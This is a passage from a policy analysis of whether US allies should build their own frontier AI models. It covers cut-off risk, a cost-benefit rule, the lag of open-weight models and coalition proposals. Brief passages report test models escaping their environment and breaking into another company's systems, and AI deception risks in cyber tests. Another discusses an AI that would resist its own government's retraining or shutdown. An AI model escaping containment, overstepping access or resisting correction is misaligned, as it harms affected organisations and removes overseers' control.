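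This weakens public pledges most, because the gains from breaking one could be enormous. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if the country seemed to benefit. Voters might mind more if the promise were to Denmark than to China, but in this scenario Denmark would also have less it could threaten in return.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they allow for uncertainty. An adversary unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, or whether the United States will get one, may need only modest reassurance to decide against a desperate war. This helps less with allies. Few of them would go to war over American AI anyway, so Washington risks less by leaving them worried, and as Healey saw, reassuring an ally takes much more than deterring an enemy.

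The stronger measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option instead of deterring its use. Forethought's version is an advanced AI that refuses to attack or subjugate middle powers, whoever gives the order. Forethought acknowledges that this would be very hard, because the refusal would have to hold even if the US government retrained the system, switched it off, built a stronger one or sent soldiers to the data centre. That would mean permanently giving an AI real political and military power, which few Americans would accept in order to reassure Denmark. Denmark also couldn't verify the guarantee by inspecting the software, because it would have to judge whether the AI would win a fight with the US government.

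More limited steps look achievable. One option Patell and Guest list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Another is to set rules for how officials may use the models. Private ownership weakens most of the other instruments but might help a little here, because a company can refuse a use that the government wants. Anthropic did so over domestic surveillance, though the government blacklisted it afterwards. Forethought wants allies to start by asking to see the specs of the models that the US government uses, and to do so soon, because it expects them to lose bargaining power as the American lead grows.

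## When an ally would be better off with its own AI

An ally that doesn't trust any of these arrangements can try to build a frontier model itself, as Britain and France built their own bombs. Under the earlier decision rule, a bomb is worth building if the average loss it would prevent is greater than its cost plus the penalties. The same comparison works for AI with two changes. First, an ally can lose access to a model in peacetime, so the share of time it expects to be cut off replaces the chance of a crisis. Second, an ally can download a free model, so the benefit of building its own is only the extra protection it gives over the free one.

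Building then makes sense if

x · D · (e − f) > K + S.

Here x is the share of time the ally expects to spend cut off, and D is what it would lose in a full year without any advanced AI. Its own model would prevent a share e of that loss, and a free fallback would prevent a share f. K is the yearly cost of the model, and S is the yearly cost of Washington's reaction. Like the nuclear version, the rule is an illustration and does not come from the literature.

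### How often, and for how long

The June order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for 18 days, about 5 per cent of a year. The stronger model, Mythos 5, took longer to return. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not start testing it until September, so the interruption for European cyber defence was closer to three months.

One case is not enough to estimate the chance of another cut-off well. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that June was not an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Washington has also set up a standing process for reviewing models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

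Commercial interests, however, discourage cut-offs, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Macron warned at a G7 lunch in June, with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the table, that switching models off overnight would hurt the American companies too. Further interruptions of weeks or months still seem quite likely, but a cut-off lasting most of a year would cost the United States much more, and no ally has yet experienced one.

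### What the ally would lose

If an ally were cut off from American AI, attackers would keep most of their tools, and a hospital that had lost its American model would still have to defend against them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group had used ordinary commercial accounts, where a rule based on nationality is hard to enforce. Attackers can also use freely available models, which require no account. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that one such model could cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

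The immediate damage is probably smaller than this suggests. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, much defensive work, such as reviewing code, sorting through logs and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and fixing those protects a country more cheaply than training a model.

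The loss outside cyber security is harder to judge. On 19 June 2026, a week after the order, Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed that if American firms learn which material to use a few months before European ones do, it may hardly matter while a new product takes 24 months to leave the production line. The lead would matter more if AI sped up testing and manufacturing, because the leader would begin every round of improvement earlier. So D is probably modest now but may grow quickly, and an ally deciding whether to build has to guess its size several years ahead.

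### How far a free model replaces the frontier

Researchers measure how far the fallback, an open-weight model, lags behind proprietary models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies, for each major open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. The lag is the number of days between the two models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo.

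Others have measured the lag differently. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, relays an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, based on how long a task each model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to one from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests of hacking skills by Britain's AISI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of those skills.

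| What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, American open-weight models only | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of task completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| General ability, US government evaluation, July 2026 | about 6 months | National Law Review |
| Separate cyber tasks | 4–5 months | The Decoder |
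| Simulated attack on a company network | about 7 months | The Decoder |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months | Barry |

Open-weight models trail the frontier by more in cyber security than in general, and cyber security is where an ally would most miss having frontier models. Even a lag of a few months can make a large difference in practice. In July, British and American government testers ran an earlier Kimi model, K3, on AISI's simulated 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. AISI considers its network simulations weaker evidence than its separate tasks because it has fewer simulations. The simulations also leave out the active defenders that a real attacker would probably meet.

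The gap is wider than the table shows for anybody who has to rely on the fallback. Raschka compares open models with those on public sale, but the companies selling them may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A downloaded model also falls further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Running such a model also takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 requires 64 or more specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index Mozilla used, by its figures.

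An ally that wants this insurance therefore needs the weights on its own machines before anything goes wrong. In July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Neither government could easily take back a copy that an ally had stored. An allied government that refuses to run Chinese software on sensitive networks could still use Ergo, but would be about six months behind instead of three.

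These figures set a high standard for an ally's own model, because it has to be better than the one anyone can download. A national model released six months behind the frontier would be no better than Ergo, whose weights Amazon has already published.

### What it costs to keep up

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, *Sovereign by necessity* projects that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a run costs $1 billion that year, one in 2030 would cost about $14 billion at the slower rate and $43 billion at the faster one. The paper notes that growth may be slowing as power and capital run short. But an ally would have to pay again for each new generation of models, and the final run is a small part of the total cost.

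Leicht told Reed that a competitive allied project would need something like $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion. He called these educated guesses. He also guessed that the project would need 3 million chips of Nvidia's recent Blackwell class, which allows a rough check of the total. *Sovereign by necessity* puts a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion and 130–180 megawatts. Thirty such clusters would draw 4–5.4 gigawatts and cost $90–150 billion, not including researchers, failed experiments, electricity or replacement chips. The $500 billion total is therefore high but not absurd. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips between them, at most a sixth of what Leicht thinks is necessary.

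The cost of matching an AI model falls quickly after its release. Better training methods alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months, so after two years an ally could match a billion-dollar model with an eighth of the computing power. This helps a country that only wants AI good enough to keep its services running, but not one that wants to match an attacker who has this year's model.

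### How Washington might react

No treaty forbids an ally from building a frontier model, so doing so carries no automatic penalty. Leicht still expects it to antagonise the United States, which could respond with tariffs or by cutting the intelligence cooperation that Europeans depend on, especially over Ukraine. He sees no clever AI policy that would protect an ally from that. In the rule, S depends mainly on what else the ally needs from Washington, which for most allies includes the nuclear umbrella.

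Washington could also stop the project directly, because the chips are American and so are the best coding agents. These AI systems write and test software, and they now do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Researchers who moved to Europe and lost access to American agents would work more slowly, while the laboratories they had left kept improving their agents. Leicht also asks why officials who thought Fable 5 too dangerous for the open market would sell Europeans the chips to build an equivalent that the United States could not control.

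In November, the Commerce Department extended its chip export controls to remote use, issuing a rule on foreigners who reach advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule targets countries under arms embargoes, plus five more that will need licences. Allies are not the target, but if they built their own AI on American chips, they would be relying on hardware whose use Washington expects to regulate after export.

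An ally gains most from building its own AI if Washington is going to withhold its models for long periods, but a government willing to do that would be very unlikely to sell the ally 3 million chips. The ally would have to buy them while relations were still good, when it had the least reason to spend the money. Washington had to block the sale of a French plant to stop South Korea's bomb, but the United States makes the essential equipment for AI itself.

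### A worked example

Suppose a group of allies would lose $1,000 billion in a full year without any advanced AI. Their own model would prevent 90 per cent of the loss, and a downloaded one would prevent 70 per cent. Their own model would cost $125 billion a year, which is Leicht's $500 billion spread over four years. Suppose also that Washington does not retaliate. Everything in this example except Leicht's figure is invented.

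If the allies were cut off for a full year, their own model would save them $200 billion more than the free one would. Building it pays off only if they expect to be cut off more than 62.5 per cent of the time (125/200). An 18-day cut-off every year would be about 5 per cent of the time.

| What changes | Building pays if the allies are cut off for more than |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 62.5% of the time |
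| American penalties cost $50 billion a year | 87.5% |
| Customers pay half the model's cost | 31% |
| A year without advanced AI costs twice as much | 31% |
| The free model prevents only 40% of the loss | 25% |
| Both of the last two | 12.5% |
| The free model prevents 80% of the loss | Never |
| The allies' own model prevents only 80% of the loss | Never |

Whether allies should build their own model depends most on the gap between that model and the free one. If the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, building is never worthwhile, however unreliable Washington is. If it grows to 50 points and the stakes double, three months without access every two years would be enough to justify building. How often cut-offs happen matters much less as long as they last only weeks.

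The fallback looks cheap by the same numbers. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that a country could run capable models on machines it controls for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if the allies together spent $10 billion a year on this, it would pay for itself if they were cut off for more than about five days a year. The example probably understates the benefit because it treats every day of a cut-off alike. In June, businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work stopped in the middle of tasks, and a rehearsed fallback is most useful in those first days.

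### An old bomb and an old model

Most allies that doubted the nuclear umbrella still did not build a bomb. The AI rule gives them even less reason to build a frontier model, though on different grounds.

A nuclear arsenal keeps much of its value as it ages. The bombs at Büchel and Ghedi descend from a 1960s design, but an attacker would have no less reason to fear them. Delivery systems become obsolete, as Britain's bombers did, but a state could replace them once a generation. A frontier model, by contrast, falls behind free alternatives within months unless its owner trains a new one, so an ally that stops paying for training would soon have nothing better than what it could have downloaded.

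An ally faces fewer legal barriers to building its own AI than to building its own nuclear weapons. South Korea would have to leave the NPT to build a bomb, but it could openly build a frontier model without breaking its treaties. But many allies had their protection confirmed as part of the bargain that came with the NPT. There is no similar bargain for AI, and no agreed rule limits how the United States may respond to an ally that builds its own.

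The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that an unfinished AI project can still be useful. An unfinished bomb deters nobody, and a state is in most danger in the years between starting a nuclear programme and completing it. A model somewhat worse than the best can still write software and check a power company's code. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the leading open models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business. An ally can therefore stop at any point on the way to the frontier and keep something useful, and an enemy has little reason to attack it for trying.

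Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a precedent that favours an ally building its own AI. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance. *Sovereign by necessity* calls the parallel with frontier AI close, because it shows that friends will duplicate a service when they cannot be sure of it. But the paper puts the combined cost of Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts at tens of billions of dollars, well below the cost of a single year of Leicht's project. Unlike frontier models, navigation satellites do not become obsolete in six months.

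### Assured access and a fallback

*Sovereign by necessity* concludes that training at the frontier is unrealistic for any state except the United States and China. It argues that other states need assured access to sufficient capability and a fallback they run themselves. It recommends that essential services use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, keep an open-weight model on domestic machines, and regularly practise switching to it. A cut-off like the one in June would then leave them with worse AI instead of none. The paper notes that in June Washington similarly advised its own national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

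Leicht had recommended much the same mixture in *Import Imperatives* in April, before the cut-off. Chatham House adds that simply aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a state that faces an acute security threat or has little technical capacity, because the state gets advanced technology quickly without the cost of developing it.

The worked example supports this position, but the position is weakest during the months when an attacker has the better model. The paper acknowledges this and calls a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Its advice on suppliers is also harder to carry out than it sounds, because two American suppliers give little protection against an American order, and a second supplier in another producer country would have to be Chinese.

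### A pooled project

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized countries build frontier models together. A few governments would start by sharing costs and decisions, and the group would expand once its institutions worked. Sweden, for example, could bring low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could bring computing power or specialised data.

Their best argument is about who decides how models are trained, which the decision rule leaves out. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. AISI also said that Mythos 5's behaviour in cyber tests was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. An ally with perfect access to these models would still have no say in how their developers train them. Hatz and Andersson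 Lipcsey think a partnership of democracies could reward honesty in training and take its time, though they concede that nothing guarantees this. The partnership also would not make the American models safer, and those would still be on the market.

Computing power is the main obstacle. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to last through 2030. They place some hope in distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries train one model together. Members could combine their chips without building one very large site, but they would have no more chips in total, and nobody has yet shown that the newer techniques work at the scale of the largest models.

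### An all-out attempt

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that an ally must build its own frontier AI if such AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally can rely on Washington to share it. Without its own system, the ally would be at the mercy of those who have one. Every cheaper strategy depends on one of his two premises being false. If both hold, D is enormous and f is close to zero, so the rule supports building.

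He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join because they depend too heavily on American security guarantees. Washington could also break up the group by offering a member such as Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls, so he wants members to hand over most of their money and equipment at the start. This matches the nuclear record fairly well, since France was able to defy the United States but South Korea was not.

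Leicht doesn't expect the joint project to happen. He told Reed that probably no treasury would gladly pay its share of a project with no business case and so much exposure to American pressure. He also says readers may take his essay as either a plan or a proof that the plan is hopeless. guywj worries that the second reading will become an excuse to do nothing, and suggests that the same countries first bargain together for access. If the coalition fell apart, they would learn that without spending $500 billion, and if it held but the bargaining failed, they could use it to build their own AI.

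Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues against the general claim that latecomers should leave such industries to the leaders. South Korea built its POSCO steelworks despite that advice, and in 1981 the World Bank called it the most efficient steel producer in the world. Japan and Germany are now planning national AI models against similar advice. POSCO's success should make experts less sure that a country cannot catch up. But once POSCO had learned to make steel as well as its rivals, it could sell that steel for decades, whereas an AI developer that catches up has to do so again the following year.

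### A reserve capacity to build

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) borrows the idea of latency from the nuclear debate. Japan has no bomb, but it has the plutonium and the industry to make one fairly quickly. Ward-Jackson and McBride want a coalition of European governments to prepare in the same way to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis, because they estimate that a fully independent European technology industry would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The preparation has five parts: a permanent programme that adapts open-weight models, shared data and computing power, trained people, government offices that practise changing suppliers, and an agreed trigger, comparable to NATO's Article 5, for when to start building. Unlike Japan's plutonium, most of this would also be useful in peacetime. The plan would work well for adapting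 an existing model, which takes little computing power, but training a large new one during a cut-off would need chips that the coalition had already bought.

### Deciding before the facts are in

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the right strategy depends on two things nobody yet knows: how fast the frontier moves, and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. These are close to D and e − f in the rule, and the result of the worked example depended on the same gap. The danger is greatest where progress is fast and the gap is large, a scenario they call "Chokepoint World". There, computing power brings dramatic gains, laboratories learn to stop rivals copying their work, and the United States has both the means and the motive to ration its best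 models. Even so, they do not conclude that every ally should build its own AI. They argue that control over some part of the supply chain that American companies need is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in this one.

Current measurements do not show the gap widening. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025. But one successful method for preventing imitation could widen it again, and *Sovereign by necessity* also warns that nothing guarantees the gap will stay small.

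Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that long development times make delay especially dangerous, and Leicht's estimate puts a price on that delay. Suppose a coalition can build now for $500 billion, or wait a year and build only if it has to, for $700 billion. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of having to build is below 500/700, or 71 per cent. If starting late also caused $200 billion in losses, that threshold would fall to 500/900, or 56 per cent. A government that thinks it is less likely than not to have to build should therefore wait, and buy its fallback in the meantime. The calculation assumes that Washington will still sell the chips a year later, and doubt about that is an ally's best reason to start early.
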